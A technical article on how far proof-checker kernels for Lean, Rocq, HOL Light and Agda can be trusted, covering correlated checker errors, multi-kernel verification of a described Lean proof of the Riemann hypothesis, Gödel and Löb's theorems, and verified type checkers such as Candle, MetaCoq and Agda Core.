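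Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities independently write the same program from one specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

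Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about 126 inputs with more than one failure. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption for this problem, but were careful not to claim that the same figures would hold for other kinds of software.

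The programs had no code in common, so why did they fail together? Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a mathematical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and different people tend to make mistakes on the hard ones. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two separately written programs then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

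chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two checkers failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the product of their average failure probabilities. The true probability also includes the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice joint failure is always more likely than independence predicts.

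Two checkers can miss the same invalid proofs far more often than chance would predict, even if their developers never spoke to each other. Suppose that 1% of invalid proofs are tricky, that each checker independently misses a tenth of the tricky ones, and that neither misses any of the others. Each checker then misses one invalid proof in 1,000. Both miss one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate expected if their errors were independent across all invalid proofs.

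A second version still helps a great deal. Knight and Leveson reported in a follow-up paper that a majority vote among three of their programs failed about 19 times less often than a single program did on average. Users of proof checkers can do better than a vote by requiring every checker to accept the proof. By the counts in the original experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while two programs picked at random would both fail on about 13. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton argued that several versions remain the better choice because nobody knows how to make one version as reliable as several together.

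### What Lean's checkers have in common

The Arena's results resemble Knight and Leveson's. Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof, making 29 such errors in total. If those errors were spread at random over the 97 invalid proofs, they would involve about 25 different proofs, but they involve only 14. Six entries accept the same invalid proof, a test called rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested.

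The errors also cluster by subject. Of the 29, 16 are on tests with "nested" in their names, and the Collatz bug was in the same area. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, since authors working separately would still find the same part of the logic difficult.

The comparison has limits. People add tests to the Arena because they expect checkers to fail them, so some clustering is inevitable. The 36 entries also aren't all separate programs. Two of the six that share the error are versions of a checker called metalean, and another two have the related names nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran. Counting entries with the same base name as one leaves 28, four of which share the error.

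The simplest reason checkers share errors is that they share code. For instance, kefir and kefir-wasm come from the same version of the same source code, so their agreement is evidence about the compiler and runtime but not about kefir's logic. A translation into another language is only slightly more independent. lean4lean, the Lean version of the official C++ kernel, follows the original so closely that it "likely shares some implementation bugs", according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. A translation can still catch errors that depend on C++, but if the original lacks a check, the translation probably will too.

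People who write a checker from scratch still need to know what the right behaviour is, and for many details their only guide is the official kernel. In January 2026 the Arena marked nanoda wrong because it accepted a "theorem" whose statement wasn't a proposition. Breitner agreed that nobody could prove `False` that way, but he thought checkers should match the official kernel because there was little else to use as a specification. Bailey added the check, which did no harm and made nanoda stricter. But if the official kernel had a mistaken rule that nobody had noticed, copying its behaviour would spread the mistake to every checker.

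The tests have a similar effect. Breitner reported in February that they had already led to fixes in nanoda and lean4lean. But when every author fixes the same 97 known problems, the remaining faults are the ones no test covers, so the Arena can't show whether the checkers share them.

AI systems could make this worse. If several people ask the same model to write a kernel, the kernels may share the model's errors about Lean's logic, even if they have different authors and programming languages. There is some evidence of similar overlap outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Whether this also happens with kernels is unknown. vow-lean-kernel is openly the work of an AI agent, but the Arena's results table doesn't show how much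 of the other entries AI systems wrote. Requiring authors to declare this would be useful.

Checkers can also be made to fail differently. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two programs can fail together even less often than independence predicts if their teams use different methods that have trouble with different inputs. Dedukti is closer to this than another direct implementation of Lean's rules, because it would handle inductive types through rewrite rules. A new checker for Lean would therefore probably be more useful if its author chose a different method for nested types and didn't read the official kernel's code.

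### Checking the 17-million-line proof

The largest test of this approach so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly stated that the proof was correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement.

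Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities ran the official kernel, two checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and third-party checkers in other languages. The checkers read an export rather than the source files. con-leche and con-ron come with machine-checked proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

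Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. The table shows how things stood on 22 November.

| Check | Result | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | No errors | Missing or broken parts of the proof |
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted | Theorems that code added without a kernel check |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted | Slips specific to the C++ kernel |
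| nanoda on the full export | Accepted | Bugs in the official kernel that nanoda doesn't share |
| con-leche on the full export | Accepted | Bugs in the other kernels that con-leche doesn't share |
| Official kernel on the full export | Still running | Differences between the export and the compiled files |
| Listing the axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones | A hidden assumption |
| Two comparison tools | All five main theorems match | A switched or weakened statement |
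| Rebuilding on an isolated machine | Identical export | Tampering or errors on the first machine |

Most of these results appear in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the lean4lean result and describes the official kernel's unfinished run. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the rebuilt export, more than 61.5 billion bytes long, matched the original byte for byte. It also says nanoda has been formally proved correct, but this looks like a mistake, since the joint statement makes that claim about con-leche and con-ron.

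The running times are less certain. *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), from the news aggregator HeadTopics, gives about 28 minutes for nanoda and just over 3 minutes for con-leche. In the Arena, con-leche needs 17 minutes of processor time for Mathlib, whose export is less than a tenth the size of this proof's. The 3-minute figure is probably wrong unless con-leche ran on very many processor cores.

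The five named checkers represent roughly three separate designs: the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche. lean4lean is a translation of the official kernel, and con-ron probably shares a design with con-leche, since the two decline exactly the same nine tests in the Arena. An invalid proof would have to get past all three designs, and nobody had tailored them to this proof, so an accidental error is very unlikely to have survived.

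The checks that used the full export all relied on lean4export. Rebuilding the export on another machine can't reveal a bug in that tool, because the same bug would produce the same bytes again. The module-by-module checks help because they used Lean's compiled files instead of the export. All the checkers implement Lean's logic, so their results also depend on that logic being consistent.

According to ENTER.CO, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

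## What a checker can and cannot prove about itself

Agreement among Lean's checkers does not show that Lean's logic is consistent. Consistency is a mathematical claim, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic strong enough to do ordinary mathematics can prove its own consistency.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's result concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a program can apply mechanically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the rough statement that a consistent system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem is limited to consistent systems because an inconsistent one proves every statement, including the false statement that it is consistent. The logics of Lean, Rocq and HOL Light all contain far more arithmetic than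 the theorem requires.

A computer can store any proof as a number, so "A has a proof" can be stated in arithmetic as "some number encodes a valid proof of A." We write □A for the statement that the system, T, proves A. Since □A is a statement about numbers, we can reason about it within T.

The consistency of T is the statement that T does not prove `False`. Since "not s" means "s implies `False`", this is written □False → False. It is the reflection principle □A → A, by which A follows from "A is provable", in the case where A is `False`.

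### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that a system T can prove □A → A only if T already proves A.

The derivation needs three facts about provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits them in this form to Löb. The names used here are only labels.

- **Checking:** if T proves A, then T proves □A. Given an actual proof, T can confirm by calculation that it is valid.
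- **Chaining:** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- **Self-checking:** T proves □A → □□A. This is the checking fact again, now proved inside T.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's general method for building such sentences gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A. In words, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A".

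Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Each line of the table is something that T then proves.

| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → A) | One half of the equivalence for L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → A)) | Checking, from step 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → A) | Chaining, from step 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Chaining again, from step 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Self-checking |
| 6 | □L → □A | Steps 4 and 5 |
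| 7 | □L → A | Step 6 and the assumption □A → A |
| 8 | L | Step 7 and the other half of the equivalence |
| 9 | □L | Checking, from step 8 |
| 10 | A | Steps 7 and 9 |

Gödel's theorem follows if A is `False`. A system that proves □False → False also proves `False`, so a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

A could also be Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean can prove "if Lean's logic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. Once it has proved the conjecture, this reflection principle adds nothing. A system that could prove □A → A for every A would prove every statement, so it would be inconsistent.

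This limit does not affect ordinary checking, because a kernel that receives a proof of A can check it and accept A without any reflection principle. The limit matters when a system has to accept A without receiving a proof, based on a general argument that some other program accepts only what T can prove.

### Why a self-proof would be weak evidence

If a checker accepted a proof that its own logic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, either the logic would be inconsistent, the checker would be faulty, or the statement would not correctly express consistency.

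Gödel's theorem does not forbid a proof that the checking program follows its rules. But the checker's own acceptance of that proof is weak evidence, because a faulty checker might accept a wrong proof through the very fault the proof is supposed to rule out. In the extreme case, a program that accepts every file also accepts a proof of its own correctness.

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light and used it to verify a model of its own kernel, gives two replies to this objection in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). The first is that a bug nobody had noticed anywhere else would be unlikely to turn up in just this proof. The second is that HOL Light can record its proofs for checking in Isabelle, which implements a similar logic with very different code.

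The argument from coincidence works for accidental bugs, but it fails if someone wrote the proof to exploit a bug, since a proof of `False` can be used to prove any statement, including "this checker is correct". Re-checking the proof in Isabelle is the better reply.

### How Harrison verified HOL Light in HOL Light

A stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent, and Harrison used this to get around Gödel's theorem. HOL Light's logic, called HOL, starts with a type of truth values and a type of "individuals", and builds function types from them. One of its three axioms, the axiom of infinity, makes the number of individuals infinite. Harrison proved two theorems in HOL Light:

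- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an extra axiom about large sets, called I, proves that full HOL is consistent.

Both proofs build a model that assigns a set to every type and a member of that set to every expression of that type. They then show that each of HOL's ten inference rules derives only true statements from true statements. `False` is not true in the model, so no sequence of rules can derive it.

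The two proofs differ in how large a model they need. Without the axiom of infinity, a model with one individual is enough. There are 2 truth values, 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 functions from those 4 to truth values. Each type is interpreted as a finite set, and any infinite set is large enough to hold them all. Full HOL has an infinite set, so it can build this model.

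With the axiom of infinity, there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers. The functions from individuals to truth values form a larger infinite set, the functions from those to truth values form a larger one still, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any single set is big enough to hold them all. Axiom I provides one by asserting that some set is larger than the set of natural numbers and also larger than the collection of all subsets of any set smaller than itself. Ordinary set theory proves that such a set exists, so most mathematicians already accept Axiom I.

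The theorem about the weaker logic is still useful. Harrison reports that almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and that those bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

HOL allows two different variables to have the name x if their types differ. For example, a function can receive a truth value x and return the other x, whose type α is unspecified, so that it ignores its input. If a user replaces α with the type of truth values and the kernel renames neither variable, the two variables merge and the function returns its input. HOL Light's code for preventing this is intricate, and Harrison was relieved to have finally convinced himself that it was right.

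John Harrison verified a model of the HOL Light kernel, not the kernel itself. He translated about 400 lines of OCaml into HOL by hand and left out the rules for defining new constants and types. He also knew that OCaml programs could alter a string after creating it, which left the kernel's data imperfectly protected, but his model did not account for this.

### Lean's logic and inaccessible cardinals

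The corresponding result for Lean is Carneiro's 2019 proof that its logic is consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, stays consistent when one adds, for every natural number n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size, larger than that of the natural numbers, that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by merging a smaller number of smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that inaccessible cardinals exist.

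Carneiro's model of Lean needs such large sets because Lean has universes, which are types whose members are types. Each universe belongs to a larger one and is closed under forming function types and inductive types. In the model, an inaccessible cardinal sets the size of each higher universe. A false proposition is the empty set, and a true one is a set with a single member, which represents its proof. Every Lean proof corresponds to a member of the set for the statement it proves, so `False`, which is the empty set, has no proof. Each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so modeling it requires only finitely many inaccessible cardinals.

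The abstract of Carneiro's thesis calls the result optimal, meaning that no weaker assumption would suffice. Broekhoff (2025) reproduces the abstract in *Don’t trust, verify*, a seminar talk on the guarantees behind Lean. The result is optimal because Lean can build models of ZFC with any given number of inaccessible cardinals. If ZFC alone proved Lean consistent, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

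Carneiro's consistency proof still holds, although he later found an error in his proof of unique typing, the property that any two types of the same expression are equal. He now lists that property as a conjecture. He can build the model for the consistency proof without it, but he needs some version of it to prove that a checking program works correctly. The consistency proof was done on paper and does not cover Lean 4's nested inductive types or its rule for structures. In January 2025, Broekhoff still listed a machine-checked consistency proof as a future step.

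Mathematicians also want more than consistency, because a consistent system can prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", because otherwise ZFC could prove its own consistency. But the added axiom is then false, and the enlarged system proves it.

In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino close this gap for statements in second-order arithmetic, a language for describing natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. They show that such a statement is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. In their example, a mathematician who accepts that set theory and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture can conclude that the conjecture is true, not just that Lean's results are free of contradiction. The same goes for the Riemann hypothesis, which has an equivalent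 form in this language.

They have formalised one direction of the argument in Lean, from set theory to Lean. Trusting Lean depends on the other direction, from Lean to set theory, which relies on Carneiro's model and is still on paper. They suggest formalising it in Isabelle's version of set theory, which would also make it possible to translate Lean proofs of such statements into set-theoretic ones.

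### Proving that a program follows its rules

A program can follow inconsistent rules perfectly, as Lean's kernel does when a user adds an axiom that proves `False`. So the claim that a program accepts only what its rules allow is separate from the claim that those rules are consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out proving the first.

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's work with the rules for definitions that he had left out. They worked in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, and distinguished three claims about the HOL Light kernel.

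| Claim | Meaning | Can HOL prove it about HOL? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct implementation | Every theorem that the kernel returns follows by the rules | Yes |
| Soundness | In every model, the rules lead from true statements to true statements | Yes |
| Consistency | The rules and axioms never yield `False` | Only with an extra assumption |

The rule that began the HOL Light-style proof of `and_flip` shows how a proof of correct implementation works. The kernel function for this rule takes a statement p, checks that p has the type of truth values, and returns the theorem that p follows from p. Kumar and colleagues proved in HOL4 that if the function succeeds on a well-formed expression, the rules allow the theorem it returns. They did the same for every other function in the kernel. Software then translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical definition,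 and proved the translation correct. This formalisation grew into the proof assistant Candle.

Gödel's theorem does not rule out the soundness proof, because soundness does not require any model to exist. If the axioms of HOL had no model, the soundness theorem would still be true, but only vacuously. To guard against an error in their definitions, the researchers also repeated Harrison's proof that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

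HOL4 is itself unverified, so one unverified program was being used to check another. Kumar and colleagues answer that other systems can re-check the exported proof, and that the work also exposes mistakes. It revealed several errors in an older formal description of HOL's meaning, written for the proof assistant ProofPower. Nobody had carried out formal proofs about that description.

They also considered running the whole proof through the verified kernel, which they thought would come closer to true self-verification than any theorem prover had. They admitted that even then, a broken kernel might fail to detect a mistake in its own correctness proof.

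### Trusting another reasoner with the same logic

Löb's theorem also limits what one reasoning system can conclude about another. This interested the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. *New report* (2015) explains that MIRI's papers keep citing Löb because his theorem shows what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. Self-modifying systems have to do this.

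Suppose a program acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it is evaluating a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot list every action the successor will take, and can establish only that the successor will have proved each one safe in T. To conclude that the actions are safe, it needs the reflection principle for statements it has not yet proved, which Löb's theorem rules out. The program could accept a successor with a weaker logic, but if each generation's logic must be weaker than the last, the logic eventually becomes useless.

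Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built a tool in HOL4 that takes a statement φ and proves the reflection principle "if HOL proves φ, then φ". The proof requires the extra assumption that some type in HOL is as large as an inaccessible cardinal and larger than the type of individuals.

The method uses two copies of the logic. HOL4 works in outer HOL, and inner HOL is a description of the same logic as data inside outer HOL.

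1. The large type supplies enough sets to build a model of inner HOL in outer HOL.
2. By the soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues, whatever inner HOL proves is true in that model.
3. The tool goes through φ piece by piece and proves that each piece means the same in the model as it does outside. For example, it proves that the inner symbol for "add 1" stands for the real operation of adding 1.
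4. The inner copy of φ is therefore true in the model exactly when φ is true.
5. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true.

Most of the work went into matching the meanings, which took about 1,800 lines of program code and 1,000 lines of proof script. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the worst unforeseen difficulty came from polymorphism, HOL's use of expressions that work for many types at once. The project was partly meant to find such engineering problems, which the theory alone didn't reveal.

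The tool works even if φ is false, in which case the theorem amounts to "HOL does not prove φ". This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the conclusion depends on an assumption that inner HOL does not have. If proofs in inner HOL may assume one inaccessible cardinal, outer HOL has to assume two. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman had studied towers of theories like this, in which each theory adds reflection for the ones below. The proof assistant Nuprl used this idea by numbering its reflection steps, so that a step at level 5 can rely only on proofs whose reflection steps are below level 5.

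A fixed tower is awkward for a system that may replace itself any number of times. Fallenstein and Kumar's remedy, called model polymorphism, leaves the height of the tower as a variable. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. In slightly simplified notation:

- Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any versions it allows to replace it, behave safely through t updates.
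- Large(t) means that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each bigger than the one before.

The system installs version v only if it receives a HOL proof that, for every t, Large(t) implies Safe(t, v). Suppose engineers have checked the original system by ordinary means up to its first update, and want to know that it stays safe through three updates. They assume Large(3). Any version v that the system installs comes with a proof that, in the case t = 2, Large(2) implies Safe(2, v). Reflection lets the engineers conclude Safe(2, v) from the existence of this proof. This step requires one extra inaccessible cardinal, which Large(3) supplies. Version v is therefore safe through the two remaining updates, and the original system is safe through all three.

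The developers of v can use the same argument in the proof they must supply. Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so the cardinals do not run out. Every version can use the same logic and installation rule as the version before it. Someone outside the system still has to accept Large(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that assuming a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is much stronger than assuming an inaccessible one does, is more than enough, and that set theorists often make this assumption.

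The paper proves the reflection theorem but does not build a self-replacing system. MIRI's stated next goal was toy agents that reason this way. An actual system would also need a correct proof checker and a definition of Safe that captures what its designers care about. Milawa, a prover that can replace its own checker, avoids the need for larger cardinals by requiring a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could have proved.

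### How much doubt attaches to the logics

In the talk that presented his paper, Harrison (2006) also gave the case for not worrying about bugs in provers, which is that they rarely produce an apparent proof of a real result and that mistakes in specifications are more likely. But he cited at least one real failure, in which someone announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem and the proof turned out to depend on a bug in the prover.

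Errors have occurred in the logics as well as in the programs. Early versions of HOL let users define a constant by an expression that mentioned a type variable missing from the constant's own type. Suppose c is defined as "all members of type α are equal". Its type is the type of truth values, which doesn't mention α. The definition makes c true if α is a type with one member, but false if α is the type of truth values, which has two. True therefore equals false, and the logic is inconsistent even if the program implements it perfectly.

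The fault was in a rule for extending HOL with definitions, not in the core logic, which goes back to Alonzo Church's type theory of 1940 and can be proved consistent in ordinary set theory. Rules for definitions are harder to get right. Isabelle, for instance, lets users define the same constant differently for different types. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu proved on paper that a logic with this feature is consistent, and Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach based a machine-checked proof on theirs in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*.

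Lean's logic requires a large-cardinal assumption beyond ordinary set theory, which Carneiro's thesis describes as relatively weak. Set theorists would be far more surprised by a contradiction in that assumption than Lean's developers would be by another bug in their 20,000-line kernel. Most doubt about Lean therefore concerns the kernel's code and the parts of the logic that Carneiro's proof does not directly cover.

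Harrison remarks that without a rigorous description of the logic, it isn't always clear whether an error is in the logic or in the code. The missing check behind the Collatz bug is an example. If the intended rule for nested types includes the check, the code was wrong. But developers of other checkers often treat the official kernel as the specification, and by that standard the rule was wrong.

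## Checkers for type theory that are proved correct

The proofs about HOL Light's kernel grew into Candle, a proof assistant with a verified kernel. Rocq, Lean and Agda (a programming language also used as a proof assistant) use type theory instead of HOL, and their kernels are much harder to verify. Lennon-Bertrand (2025) wrote in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* that after 30 years of attempts, nobody had yet matched Candle for a type theory like the ones these three systems use.

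### Comparing two terms means running them

In type theory, unlike in HOL, a type can contain a program, so the kernel cannot always compare two types symbol by symbol as a HOL kernel can. Let `Vec n` be the type of lists with exactly n entries. If a function expects a `Vec 5` and receives a `Vec (2 + 3)`, the kernel has to calculate 2 + 3 before it can accept the argument. Comparing types in this way is called conversion checking. Almost any program the language allows could appear in place of 2 + 3.

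The kernel can safely run a program only if the program is well-typed, since an ill-typed one may get stuck or never finish. But checking whether a program is well-typed involves comparing types, which requires the kernel to run programs. Kernels therefore rely on facts they established earlier. For example, a kernel comparing two terms assumes that both are well-typed, because rechecking this at every step would be far too slow. A correctness proof has to show that these assumptions always hold, which depends on properties of the whole type system.

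One such property is that if the rules treat the function types A → B and C → D as equal, they also treat A and C as equal. Suppose `fun (x : A) => t` has type A → B. If A → B and C → D are equal, the kernel lets a user apply the function to an argument c of type C. Running the program replaces x with c inside t. But the kernel checked t for an x of type A, so the result makes sense only if A and C are equal.

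Injectivity guarantees this. It means that if A → B equals C → D, then A equals C and B equals D. Injectivity needs a proof, even though it looks obvious, because the rules may make the two function types equal only through a long chain of other types, where each step can run a program forwards or backwards. The proof has to show that no such chain connects function types whose corresponding parts are not equal.

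Lennon-Bertrand separated three claims about a conversion checker and identified properties of the type system that are enough to prove each one.

| Claim about the checker | Properties that suffice |
|---|---|
| When it answers "equal", the terms are equal | Injectivity for types |
| When it answers "not equal", the terms are not equal | Injectivity for types and for terms |
| It always answers | Injectivity for types, and normalisation |

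Injectivity for terms means, for instance, that if the successor of a equals the successor of b, then a equals b. Normalisation means that every well-typed program eventually finishes.

Soundness requires only that the checkers never wrongly answer "equal", and proving this takes the least theory. But a program that never answers meets this requirement and is useless, so Lennon-Bertrand also proved that the checkers answer "equal" whenever their comparison rules lead to that result.

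These proofs are machine-checked in Rocq and build on the formalisation in *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023). They cover two checkers for a small type theory with functions, pairs, natural numbers and one universe. One checker keeps track of types while it compares terms, and the other ignores them, as the kernels of Rocq and Lean do. To compare a function variable x with itself, the typed checker applies both copies to a new variable y and then compares x with x and y with y. The untyped checker stops when it finds the same name on both sides. It does less work, but its correctness proof needs almost the same properties as the typed checker's.

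Comparing expressions without their types can miss equalities when a type has only one member, because all expressions of that type are equal even if their text doesn't show it. Proofs in Lean raise the same problem, since any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. Lean's kernel therefore works out the types if its first comparison fails. Lennon-Bertrand's proofs don't cover these cases, so they don't yet apply to a kernel like Lean's.

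### From Coq in Coq to MetaCoq

Bruno Barras began this line of work with a 1996 research report, *Coq en Coq*. He and Benjamin Werner verified a type checker for the Calculus of Constructions, the core from which Coq (now Rocq) grew. The calculus has functions and lets propositions quantify over all propositions, but it lacks inductive types and a hierarchy of universes. Barras and Werner proved in Coq that every program in the calculus terminates. Coq's full logic is stronger than this fragment, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof.

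In his 1999 thesis, Barras added inductive types and universes, and showed that a program can check such proofs if normalisation holds. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* reports no known formalisation of that part. Barras later proved normalisation for a large fragment with universes, using a form of set theory with inaccessible cardinals.

These results concern idealised versions of the logic, not the program that people run. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) puts Coq's kernel at around 20,000 lines of OCaml, plus about 10,000 lines of C for fast calculation. MetaCoq, now called MetaRocq, is a project to close the gap between the theory and the kernel. It grew out of Template-Coq, Gregory Malecha's tool for turning Coq's internal terms into data that a Coq program can process.

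The MetaCoq team first had to write down which rules Coq implements. Published descriptions didn't always match, and the team had to reconstruct the rules for some inductive types from the OCaml code.

The code also relied on unwritten conventions. Coq stores `f a b` as the function f with a list of two arguments, and the stored function must never itself be an application. The kernel ensures this by creating terms only through special functions. The MetaCoq team defined a simpler format that applies functions to one argument at a time, proved that its typing rules are equivalent to those for Coq's format, and did the difficult proofs in the simpler format.

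A specification reconstructed from a program may contain the program's mistakes. To test theirs, the researchers proved that it has the properties a sensible type theory should have:

- **Confluence:** if running a term in different orders gives different intermediate results, further steps can always bring them back together.
- **Type preservation:** running a term does not change its type.
- **Principal types:** every well-typed term has a most specific type. This matters because in Coq a member of a small universe also belongs to all larger ones, so a term can have many types.

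Confluence also implies that function types are injective. If a chain of running steps, forwards and backwards, connects A → B with C → D, then by confluence both can run forwards to a common result. Running a function type only changes the types inside it, so the result is a function type E → F. A and C are equal because both run to E, and B and D are equal because both run to F. The full proof also has to account for the ordering of universes.

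*Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) presented a checker proved sound, meaning that it accepts only terms that the rules allow. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) added completeness, so the checker also accepts every term that the rules allow. Both papers include a verified method for removing types and proofs from a Coq program so that the rest can run as ordinary code.

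The 2024 checker leaves out three features of Coq:

- the module system, which groups definitions into packages
- template polymorphism, which lets a definition such as `list` work at several universe levels
- η-conversion, the rule that a function f equals `fun x => f x`.

Because it lacks the last two, MetaRocq's checker cannot yet check Rocq's own standard library, according to Carneiro.

Another gap, the guard checker, affects soundness more directly. This part of Rocq's kernel is supposed to reject recursive functions that never finish, because such a function could be declared to return a proof of `False`. MetaRocq's researchers haven't verified the guard checker and instead state its properties as axioms. Carneiro lists guard checking as a past source of soundness bugs, and Sozeau reports that a new axiom, univalence, broke unstated assumptions in the algorithm. The 2021 version of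 MetaCoq also did not model the fast calculation code.

Even with these omissions, MetaRocq had passed 200,000 lines by 2025, which is about seven times as long as the kernel Sozeau described.

### Why MetaCoq assumes normalisation

Rocq accepts a function only if it always finishes, and MetaCoq's checker is a Rocq function. The checker runs the programs inside types, so it always finishes only if those programs do. The researchers therefore needed normalisation for Rocq's whole type theory.

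Coq cannot prove its own normalisation, the property that every program finishes. Normalisation implies consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof in Coq of Coq's own consistency. To see the implication, suppose there were a proof of `False` that used no assumptions. If every program finishes, running this proof would produce a finished proof of `False`. A finished member of an inductive type has to start with one of that type's constructors, as `And.intro` starts a proof of p ∧ q. `False` has no constructors, so no such proof exists.

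The MetaCoq team made normalisation an axiom. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues describe the result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. For the parts that the proof covers, users have to trust the theory's rules instead of thousands of lines of code.

That is a good exchange if the rules are more reliable than the code, and the record up to 2021 suggests they were. Sozeau wrote that, apart from the trouble with univalence, nobody had found an inconsistency in the implemented rules in 30 years, but that programming errors led to at least one reported proof of `False` a year. He also noted that most important fragments of the theory have accepted consistency proofs. No such proof covers all the features combined.

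The axiom may also be stronger than necessary. In Lennon-Bertrand's analysis, normalisation is needed only to show that the checker always reaches an answer. A checker with a fixed limit on its steps always finishes, and its "equal" answers can be proved correct using injectivity alone. However, it may reach the limit before it finishes checking a valid proof.

### Faults that MetaCoq found in the official kernel

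During the verification, the researchers found that Coq's official checker was incomplete, meaning it rejected something the rules allow. Coq's developers fixed this in version 8.14. Such a fault can't lead to a false theorem, but it can make a valid proof fail for no reason the user can see.

Carneiro mentions a bug that the team found in Rocq while working on strengthening, the property that two equal terms stay equal when a variable that neither mentions is removed from the list of assumptions. The two accounts may describe the same bug. The published descriptions don't report that the verification exposed a new way to prove `False` in Rocq, whereas Lean4Lean did expose one in Lean.

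### Agda Core

Liesnikov and Cockx (2025), in *Building a Correct-by-Construction Type Checker for a Dependently Typed Core Language*, took a less laborious approach for Agda. They consider a project on MetaCoq's scale a "herculean task", and they wanted stronger evidence than a code review provides, but without spending years on proofs about the type system.

Their checker, part of a project called Agda Core, must return a derivation whenever it accepts a term. The derivation records the typing rule that justifies each step. For an application `f a`, the checker infers that `f` has type `A → B`, checks `a` against `A`, and combines the two derivations using the rule for applications. If the programmer forgot to check `a`, there would be no derivation for it, and the checker would not compile. The derivations are only needed at compile time, so Agda removes them from the finished program.

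With this design, Liesnikov and Cockx prove that accepted terms follow the rules, but not that the checker accepts every term it should, because that would require the deeper theory they wanted to avoid. They limit the number of steps instead of proving that the checker always finishes.

The rules themselves are not yet safe, however. Agda Core doesn't check that recursive functions finish, and it doesn't check inductive types for positivity, the condition that a type may not appear as the input of a function that one of its constructors takes. The following type, written in Lean's notation, violates this condition:

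```
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

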